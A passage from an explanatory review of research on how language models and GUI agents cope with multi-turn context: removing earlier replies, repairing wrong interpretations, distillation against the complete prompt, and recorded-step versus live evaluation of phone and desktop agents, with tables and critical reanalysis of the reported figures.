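|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages with the replies removed | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Quality mostly holds when the model keeps a little of its earlier replies, but removing them all is riskier. Keeping only the last exchange resembles the shortened history that helped Gemma3 with the running sum.

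One reason so much text can be removed is that 36.4% of the user's later messages were self-contained requests, such as how to call one Python function inside another. Removing the earlier replies made little difference on these. The other messages were follow-ups, about half with concrete feedback and half without. On follow-ups, removal hurt the two models that the researchers examined more closely. The responses GPT-5.2 wrote without the earlier replies won only about 30% of comparisons, and Qwen3-4B's won about 40%.

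When the model's earlier replies are removed, it can still answer some follow-ups because the user's own words are clear enough to start again from. Other follow-ups depend on the missing reply. In one conversation, the user asked for references and then wrote that the second one wasn't working. Without the reply that listed them, the model can't tell which reference the user meant.

The replies in this main test came from the logs, so most were written by a different model from the one being tested. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better with those replies removed, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still did better with them included. Models also recovered some accuracy on 103 split maths problems when their earlier replies were left out, and this result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

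In one logged conversation, a user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for t-SNE instead. With its earlier code in context, the model copied over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug. A language model judge found such carry-over in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies. The same judge found none in the flagged cases that the researchers reran with the earlier replies replaced by unrelated text of equal length.

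They conclude that the content of the replies, not their length, causes the problem. This is plausible, but the test was bound to support it, because the judge looks for material carried over from earlier replies and is very unlikely to find any when those replies are Wikipedia passages. The comparison also lacks a rerun of the flagged cases with the original history, which would show how many disappear by chance.

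Ideally, a system would keep the replies only where they help. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict this from the conversation. Using it kept over 99% of the performance with 87% of the tokens, though its predictions of which version the judge would prefer were weak (an F1 score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect).

### Whether one repair is enough

In just over half of the failed pass-or-fail conversations in Turn Surgery, no single replacement led to success. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) looked at repair more directly, using Loci, a method that estimates which of an assistant's earlier interpretations were wrong.

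The assistant in their experiments keeps a list of constraints on what the user wants. For example, a user looking for a flight says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." Every flight it proposes from then on will be wrong, but a rejected proposal doesn't tell it which constraint is at fault. Loci considers each flight $x$ the user might have wanted and gives it a probability $b(x)$, which is lower the more constraints the flight breaks. The probability that constraint $i$ is wrong is then the total for all flights that it rules out:

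$$c_i = \sum_{x \,\text{ruled out by}\, i} b(x)$$

Suppose three flights remain possible after the rejection, with invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first breaks only the time constraint, the second breaks only the direct-flight constraint, and the third breaks both. The time constraint is therefore wrong with probability 0.7, and the direct-flight constraint with probability 0.4. These add up to 1.1, the expected number of wrong constraints. The total can exceed 1 because both constraints can be wrong at once.

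To test this, Morosini and colleagues used a game of twenty questions in which a program corrupted the assistant's interpretations at a chosen rate. With a 10% chance of corruption per turn, failed games contained 1.26 wrong interpretations on average. If each failed game contained at least one, then at least 74% contained exactly one, and a single correct repair would have removed the only wrong interpretation in those games. With a 50% chance, the average was 2.70, so one correct repair would have left an average of 1.7 wrong interpretations in place.

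The repair also has to target the right turn. At the 10% rate, the interpretation that Loci ranked as most suspect was wrong in only 50.9% of failures. This rises to 74.4% at the 50% rate, partly because there are more errors to find (a random choice gets 54.9%). Deleting the top-ranked interpretation without checking it would often remove a correct one.

The repair procedure therefore considers suspected constraints one at a time, removing a constraint if its score is high and asking the user to confirm it if the score is middling. When the score is low, it returns to the task. On average, it took 10.0 further interactions to reach the right answer, compared with 12.0 when it checked every suspected constraint with the user.

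Starting over took 63.8 interactions. This result is compatible with the advice from Laban and colleagues to open a new conversation, because their user carries all the requirements into the new message. Here, the assistant discards the information it has gathered and has to ask for it again, with the same chance of misunderstanding the answers.

Loci also did well when the errors arose naturally. When Llama 3.1 8B generated its own questions and interpreted the answers, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer interactions than the best alternative in each of four subject areas. Llama's own selections of which interpretations were wrong were considerably less useful than Loci's.

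Ordinary chat is harder to repair than Loci's lists of interpretations. Loci needs a fixed goal and a finite set of possible answers, and its program can delete each interpretation separately. In a chat, a wrong assumption is part of a reply's text and later replies may repeat it, so removing it from the first reply can leave copies in later ones. Turn Surgery avoids this by having the model rewrite everything after the change, which isn't possible in a finished conversation with a real user.

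### Training a model to answer as if it had the complete prompt

Another approach is to leave the history alone and train the model to cope with it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, use the model's own behaviour on the complete instruction as the target. They call the method canonical-context on-policy distillation. "Canonical context" is the complete prompt, "distillation" means training a student model to match a teacher's outputs, and "on-policy" means that the student learns from answers it wrote itself. One training step works like this:

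1. The student goes through a split conversation, and its own earlier replies stay in the history.
2. After the user's last piece, the student writes its final answer.
3. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the complete prompt and none of the conversation. At each point in the student's answer, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

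With $h$ for the split conversation, $c$ for the complete prompt and $y$ for the student's answer of $T$ tokens, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid h, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, y_{<t})\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows quickly when the student favours a token to which the teacher gives low probability. The method resembles DAgger, with the frozen teacher as the expert. The loss is computed only on the final answer. If training also pushed the earlier replies towards the teacher's, it would penalise the student for lacking information the user hadn't yet given, which is the same problem that gold replies have.

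The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 split maths conversations and tested it on all six tasks. The table compares this with other training on the same kind of problem (scores out of 100):

| Training | Maths, complete | Maths, split | Other five tasks, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 65.9 | 36.9 |
| Supervised training on correct final answers | 93.3 | 65.9 | 46.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 91.3 | 74.8 | 34.9 |
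| Distillation from a larger 14B teacher | 92.3 | 69.9 | 47.9 |
| Distillation from the model itself | 90.2 | 82.5 | 49.8 |

On maths, the method recovers about two thirds of the score lost when the prompt is split, and the score on complete prompts doesn't change. A larger teacher gives worse results, which fits the idea that the model already has the ability and only needs to use it in a messier context. The gain on the other tasks is less specific to distillation. Distillation gained 12.9 points on them and plain supervised training on the same histories gained 9.2, so most of the gain may come from any practice at finishing split conversations.

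This model's losses are small. Its average over complete and joined prompts fell from 64.4 to 64.2, with the clearest drop on captions and summaries from joined pieces (24.8 to 23.3). The smaller Qwen3-4B lost more on the same tasks, falling from 22.6 to 18.5. It also gained only 1.7 points on split maths, the task it had trained on, but 15.9 on the others. Lin and colleagues therefore have good evidence that training helps, but weaker evidence for their explanation of why.

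The paper's best support for that explanation comes from planted errors. Adding a wrong solution, presented as the assistant's own, to a complete maths problem lowered the untrained Qwen3-8B's score from 90.2 to 33.0, while the trained version scored 89.3. When the user suggested a wrong answer instead, the trained version scored 88.3 and the untrained model 63.1. Prompting the untrained model to start afresh or to hold back its answer raised its score on maths problems given in pieces to only 72.8 and 67.0, respectively.

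MAIGO, a related method described in its full title as "history-cleaned on-policy self-distillation", also came out in May 2026. Li and colleagues group it with the method of Lin and colleagues as a way of reducing harmful carry-over between turns. Judging by their names, MAIGO uses a cleaned-up history as its clean reference, while the method of Lin and colleagues uses a complete prompt. If so, MAIGO might suit conversations that can't be reduced to one prompt, though someone would still have to decide what to remove from the history.

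That choice matters because some replies are worth keeping. The teacher in Lin and colleagues' method never sees the conversation, so training can't reward the student for using its earlier replies. In one test that required information from an earlier assistant reply, the trained model scored 82.5, the same as on the ordinary split problems, so it hadn't learned to ignore its own replies altogether. Real follow-ups, such as the complaint about the second reference, would be a harder test.

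## Agents scored on recorded steps, in live runs and with correct help

A chat benchmark can show every model the same user messages because they are written before the test starts. On a phone, the next screen depends on the agent's last tap, so a tester who shows stored screens has to proceed as if the agent had tapped the right thing.

Many benchmarks for phone and computer agents use recorded trajectories, which are stored sequences of screens and actions from people who completed the tasks. The tester shows the agent each screen in turn and compares the agent's proposed action with the person's. In a live run, the agent acts on a working device and the tester judges the result.

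### One alarm, two tests

Take an invented task. The user wants to add an alarm for 7:30 on a phone that already has one for 7:00.

| Step | Person's action | Agent's action | Recorded test | Live run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tap the Clock icon | Swipe up to list all apps | Wrong, but the next screen shows the Clock app | The list opens and the agent taps Clock there |
| 2 | Tap the plus sign | Tap the 7:00 alarm | Wrong, but the next screen shows a blank alarm | The 7:00 alarm opens for editing |
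| 3 | Enter 7:30 | Enter 7:30 | Correct | The old alarm changes to 7:30 |
| 4 | Tap Save | Tap Save | Correct | The 7:00 alarm is gone |

The agent gets two of four steps right in the recorded test and fails the live run. The recorded test marks its two departures from the person's path as equally wrong, although the swipe was a valid route to the same app and the tap on the old alarm made the user lose that alarm. It also counts the last two actions as correct, although they changed the wrong alarm in the live run. An attentive agent would have noticed at step 3 that it was editing the wrong alarm, gone back, and finished the task a few steps late. A recorded test can't detect this recovery because the agent never sees the wrong screen.

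Write $g$ for the goal, $o_t$ for the screen at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the agent's action, with a star for anything from the recording. Then:

$$\text{Recorded:}\quad a_t \sim M(g, o_1^*, a_1^*, \ldots, o_{t-1}^*, a_{t-1}^*, o_t^*)$$

$$\text{Live:}\quad a_t \sim M(g, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The first line is gold context with screens added. The second goes further than self-conditioned evaluation of a chatbot because every $o_t$ also depends on the agent's earlier actions.

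A weakness of live runs is that testers can't compare agents step by step, because two agents that act differently then face different screens. A run of 30 actions produces a single pass or fail, and that result is noisy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, ran one of their agents 16 times on the same tasks with its randomness turned off, so that only small things such as the system date differed between runs. The agent solved 20.1% of the tasks in a single attempt, but 38.6% in at least one of the 16.

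### Whether step scores predict live success

Live runs are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use step scores instead. Three studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether this works. The studies tested agents that are now old, so how the scores rank matters more than how high they are.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DigiData*, conclude that rankings by step score are generally unreliable. Their benchmark has 309 goals in 37 Android apps. A person demonstrated each goal, and the recorded test accepts one action per step, with some tolerance for where a tap lands. In the live test, a person prepares the phone, watches the agent and judges whether it reached the goal. Sun and colleagues tested two general models and four agents that they had trained on their own demonstrations, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. All scores are percentages:

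| Agent | Recorded steps | Live, all goals | Live, apps in the training set | Live, new kinds of app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 27.8 | 26.7 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 49.2 | 39.2 | 37.9 | 40.8 |
| DigiData 1B | 67.6 | 35.0 | 38.4 | 18.4 |
| DigiData 3B | 70.7 | 44.3 | 49.5 | 20.4 |
| DigiData 8B | 70.7 | 42.1 | 45.2 | 26.5 |
| DigiData 8B with reasoning | 72.8 | 47.3 | 51.0 | 36.7 |

They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair. Step scores reached a correlation of 0.72 with the human verdicts on live runs. Language models that judged the live runs agreed more closely with those verdicts, at 0.83 to 0.94.

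Yet in the table, step scores seem to match live results better than the conclusion suggests. Of the 15 pairs among the six agents, 13 rank in the same order on recorded steps as in live runs, and one ties on steps. In the only reversal, a large one, the 1B agent scores 18.4 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL on steps but 4.2 points lower in live runs.

Wang and colleagues come to the opposite conclusion for desktop agents, and report that live success follows a power law in the step score. Their recorded test, AgentNetBench, has 100 tasks on Windows and macOS, with several accepted actions at each step. The live results come from OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 tasks on Ubuntu. They expected the two to agree best when the agent can take only 15 steps, because a short run leaves little room for recovery. Five agents appear in both sets of results:

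| Agent | Recorded steps | Live, up to 15 steps | Live, up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2 | 24.3 | 26.6 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1 | 29.7 | 34.8 |

Nine of the ten pairs of agents are in the same order on recorded steps as in live runs, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.8. The DigiData table also gives 0.8 if the tie counts as neither agreement nor disagreement, a little above the reported 0.72. The two studies therefore found about the same agreement between rankings, though one called it strong and the other called it unreliable. The relationship looks tighter among the desktop agents partly because they fall into two groups that almost any test of competence would separate, one with 3% to 4% live success and the other with 24% to 30%.

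Step limits don't explain the difference in verdict, because the five desktop agents keep the same order at 15 and 100 steps. The limit does affect the size of the error. OpenAI CUA leads OpenCUA-7B by 1.7 points at 15 steps (within the spread of OpenCUA-7B's three runs) and by 4.8 points at 100. This fits the expectation that step scores are less accurate when agents have time to recover.

The phone benchmark accepts only one action per step, yet it ranks agents about as well as the desktop benchmark, which accepts several. Accepting several should help, since an agent that swipes up to find the Clock app would not be marked wrong. Neither study marked the same set of actions both ways, which would take little effort and show how much the extra answers contribute. The phone study, by Sun and colleagues, used the same goals in both tests, while the desktop study, by Wang and colleagues, compared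 different tasks on different operating systems. Based on task choice alone, the phone study should have found the closer match.

In both reversed pairs, an agent trained on the kind of demonstrations used in the benchmark beats an outside model on recorded steps but loses to it in live runs. The 1B phone agent learned from demonstrations collected in the same way as the test recordings, and OpenCUA-7B learned from the dataset that supplied AgentNetBench. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this raises their agents' step scores. Such training teaches useful skills, but it also teaches which of several valid routes the annotators tend to take, and knowing that helps only on a recorded test. The live results by app support this reading. On apps in the training set, the 1B agent and Qwen2.5-VL score about the same (38.4 and 37.9), but on new kinds of app, Qwen2.5-VL succeeds more than twice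 as often. Step scores are therefore more useful for comparing agents with similar training than for comparing one's own agent with somebody else's.

*UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the third study, reports that agents score higher in live runs than on recorded steps. It uses 109 tasks in popular Chinese phone apps, with 545 recorded steps, an average of five per task.

| Agent | Recorded steps | Recorded tasks | Live tasks |
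|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| UItron-7B | 82.7 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| UItron-72B | 84.1 | 47.4 | 54.1 |

This doesn't contradict the other two studies, because the live score is higher only than the recorded task score, which requires every action to match the person's. At 77.4% accuracy per step, an agent would get five independent steps all right 28% of the time, close to the 29.3% that UI-TARS achieved. The three agents rank in the same order in every column.

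Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher live scores to recovery, since an agent on a real phone can go back after a wrong tap. Valid alternative routes would also raise live scores. The size of the gain is uncertain, too. The two UItron agents tested live had extra reinforcement learning that the versions tested on recorded steps lacked, so only UI-TARS, which gained 9.6 points, is the same model in both tests. The live test also dropped 23 of the 109 tasks because of problems such as failed logins. GPT-4o judged the live runs, and in the study by Sun and colleagues it gave success rates 3 to 10 points higher than human judges did, so a lenient judge could account for much of the gain.

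### Keeping the agent's own steps when they match

A recorded test differs from a live run even when the agent makes no mistake, because the history holds a stranger's actions without the agent's own reasoning. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, reduce that difference with a method they call semi-online evaluation. At each step:

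1. The agent sees the recorded screen and the history so far, and proposes an action.
2. If the action matches the person's, the agent's own action and reasoning go into the history.
3. If it doesn't match, the person's action goes into the history instead.
4. Either way, the test moves on to the next recorded screen.

With $\hat a_t$ for the agent's action and $r_t$ for its reasoning, the entry for step $t$ is

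$$h_t = \begin{cases} (o_t^*, \hat a_t, r_t) & \text{if } \hat a_t \text{ matches } a_t^* \\ (o_t^*, a_t^*) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For the alarm task, the history would contain the person's taps at steps 1 and 2 and the agent's own actions at steps 3 and 4.

Qu and colleagues tested eight models on five phone datasets with both the ordinary recorded history and the semi-online history. All eight scored higher with the semi-online history, by 0.05 to 3.7 points. Both histories contain the same correct actions and differ only in form, so the gain comes from the agent's own wording and reasoning, not from fewer errors. Chatbots, by contrast, often benefit from gold replies, which give them a good example to follow.

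Qu and colleagues replaced varying shares of the recorded history with correct steps that the agent GUI-Owl-7B had produced itself. The more of its own steps the agent saw, the better it did, and recent steps mattered more than early ones.

They then checked the step scores of six agents against live success on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks that a program can verify:

| Agent | Live | Semi-online steps | Recorded steps |
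|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.0 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 47.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 52.0 | 57.7 | 54.5 |
| UI-Venus-72B | 65.9 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4 | 67.4 | 65.5 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 67.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 |

The semi-online scores track live success somewhat better than scores from the ordinary recorded test do. Their Spearman rank correlation with live success is 0.77, compared with 0.66, and a linear fit explains 62% of the variance in live success, compared with 48%.

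That advantage is fragile, and six agents are too few to establish that the semi-online score predicts live success better than the recorded test. The two methods' rankings differ only in that the semi-online score puts Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking above Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The same paper elsewhere gives the thinking model's semi-online average as 54.8 instead of 57.7. With the lower figure, the semi-online rank correlation falls to 0.66, the same as for the recorded test, and the explained variance falls to 54%. The fit also depends heavily on the weakest agent, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Without it, the recorded scores account for 67% of the variance and the semi-online scores for 65%. The case for making the history more natural doesn't depend on this correlation.

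Step scores also rank the 4B thinking model below the 8B model without thinking, whichever history the models see, although the 4B model does better in live runs. Qu and colleagues found that thinking often lowered step scores, because it made agents' choices more varied and a recorded test gives credit only for matching the reference. They expect live runs to penalize variety less. This result fits that expectation, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single pair of models that also differ in size.

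Semi-online evaluation can't show what happens after an agent departs from the recording. It would mark the swipe to the app list wrong and erase it from the history. The agent would never see the old alarm open for editing, so nobody would learn whether it notices. Weaker agents also receive the most correction, because more of the actions in their history are the person's. Qu and colleagues describe the method as a step-level approximation that doesn't replace live testing.

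### Supplying the state, the plan or a shorter history

A tester can also leave the agent in the situation it has created and give it correct information about what to do there. Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) did this in *LUMINA* with three simple games, where a program can work out the true state and the best next action at any point, even after the agent has made mistakes.

In ListWorld, the agent has to cut a list down to a target list by removing one item at a time, from left to right. In TreeWorld, it searches a tree for a value by opening one node after another. In GridWorld, it moves across a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. The program can provide three kinds of help at every turn:

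- The supplied state is a short, accurate description of the current situation, such as what remains of the list.
- The supplied plan is a small task for this turn that requires no thinking ahead and leads to one of the best available actions.
- The pruned history removes all earlier turns and leaves only the supplied state, so it can't be used without it.

Suppose the list is [5, 8, 2, 9] and the target is [5, 9]. Positions count from zero, so the agent removes the 8 with pop(1). This moves the 2 from position 2 to position 1. An agent that still works from the original list will call pop(2) and remove the 9, which it can't put back. If the agent were given the current state, it would see [5, 2, 9]. If it were given a plan, it might learn that it should remove the 2, but it would still have to find the right position.

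Unlike gold context, this help leaves the agent's mistakes in place. A GridWorld agent that has walked the wrong way isn't moved back, and the supplied state gives its current position. Serval's reminders of the true count in the ledger task were the same kind of help.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each kind of help raised success in most cases, but the most helpful kind depended on the game. Pruning helped most in ListWorld, where old positions are misleading. The supplied state helped most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to remember which branches it hasn't explored. In GridWorld, the plan helped, the state made little difference and pruning lowered success.

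To compare model sizes fairly, they gave larger models longer tasks, so that each model without help succeeded about 30% of the time in ListWorld and TreeWorld and 75% in GridWorld. The plan helped models of every size about equally, while the supplied state helped larger models more. Pruning helped the 4B and 8B models but hurt the 14B and 32B models, and it also began to hurt GPT-4o in ListWorld. The larger models must have been getting something from their earlier turns that the state description lacks, perhaps examples of their own successful reasoning, as in the phone tests by Qu and colleagues. Otherwise, pruning should have helped them more than the smaller models, because their longer tasks contain more history that could distract them.

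The worked examples in the prompts changed between conditions along with the help. Rakhsha and colleagues rewrote them to include whatever help the agent would receive, because models did worse when the formats differed. Some of the measured benefit may come from clearer examples.

Even with correct help, the agents didn't become reliable, partly because occasional errors add up over a long task. In some settings more than 60% of an agent's actions were optimal, but its success rate was close to zero. In ListWorld, a single wrong removal ends any chance of success. A supplied plan removes the need to think ahead, but the agent still has to turn each instruction into the right command. Rakhsha and colleagues conclude that closing the rest of the gap will probably take work specific to each environment and model.

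### Correcting the turn where a run goes wrong

When an agent gets help at every turn, most of that help comes when the agent would have acted correctly anyway. He, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked in *PivotOPD* how much a single well-timed correction can do. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has up to 30 turns to do a household task such as heating an egg. A program that knows the full state of the house can compute the shortest way to finish the task from any point.

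Let $L(s_t)$ be the number of turns that this shortest way takes from state $s_t$, or infinity if the task has become impossible. He and colleagues call an action a pivotal mistake if it makes the remaining path longer:

$$L(s_{t+1}) > L(s_t)$$

An agent holding the egg at the microwave makes a pivotal mistake if it then carries the egg to the bedroom. Looking around instead would waste a turn but leave the agent no further from the goal.

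Three Qwen3 models, with 8 to 235 billion parameters, each attempted 140 tasks. A pivotal mistake occurred in 59% of their failed runs. The first such mistake came early, at a median of turn 8 to 12 depending on the model, and the agents then continued for another 18 to 21 turns on average without recovering.

Qwen3-8B had 72 such failures. He and colleagues replayed them with different corrections:

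| Replay | Success |
|---|---|
| No correction | 8% |
| Correct action at the first pivotal mistake | 59% |
| Mistake left in place, correct actions at the next two turns | 58% |

The same amount of supervision helped far more when it corrected the first pivotal mistake than when it corrected a later turn. Part of this advantage may come from timing, since a correction near the end leaves the agent few turns to use it. Correcting an equally early turn where the agent had made no pivotal mistake would separate the effect of timing from the effect of fixing the mistake.

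The last row of the table is more surprising because two correct actions after a mistake help as much as preventing it, even though the mistake stays in the history and its consequences stay in the house. This is useful for a supervisor, since it is easier to notice a mistake that has just happened than to predict one. It also suggests that seeing its own mistake does an agent little lasting harm in this game, although the second correct action may have offset some of the harm. The result depends on mistakes being reversible. An agent can fetch an egg back from the bedroom, but in ListWorld, help that arrives two turns after a wrong removal is too late.

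Many failures remain even with a perfectly timed correction. Qwen3-8B failed about 110 of the 140 tasks (79%), and 72 of those failed runs contained a pivotal mistake. A correct action at the first such mistake would rescue about 42 of them, raising the number of completed tasks from about 30 to about 72. About half of the tasks would still be unfinished. In about 30 of those, the agent failed again after the correction. In the other 38 or so, the agent never moved away from the goal but used up its turns before reaching it, so there was no single turn to correct.

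Outside a game, a supervisor also has to find the pivotal mistake without a program with access to the shortest path. He and colleagues had a larger language model read each finished run and pick out a few turns where the agent might have gone wrong. In 77.8% of failed ALFWorld runs, at least one of these turns was within one turn of the mistake the program had identified, at least twice the rate for turns chosen at random. However, the model had each run's outcome, which isn't available to a supervisor who has to step in during the run.

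Training an agent to work without the supervisor requires the same attention to timing. Standard on-policy distillation, with a better-informed copy of the model as the teacher, lowered Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 79% to 56%, but the share of all tasks that failed after a pivotal mistake only fell from 51% to 49%. Training reduced the median probability of the original mistakes from 0.999 to less than 0.00001. However, the probability of the correct action stayed below 1% at every pivotal turn that He and colleagues examined, so the model had mostly learned to make a different mistake.

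Their method therefore adds training on the turns just after a mistake, with a correct action for each situation the agent's own actions led to. DAgger does the same for robots. After this training, Qwen3-8B recovered from pivotal mistakes more than three times as often as after standard distillation. On a set of real software bugs, the method raised the share that another model fixed by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for standard distillation.
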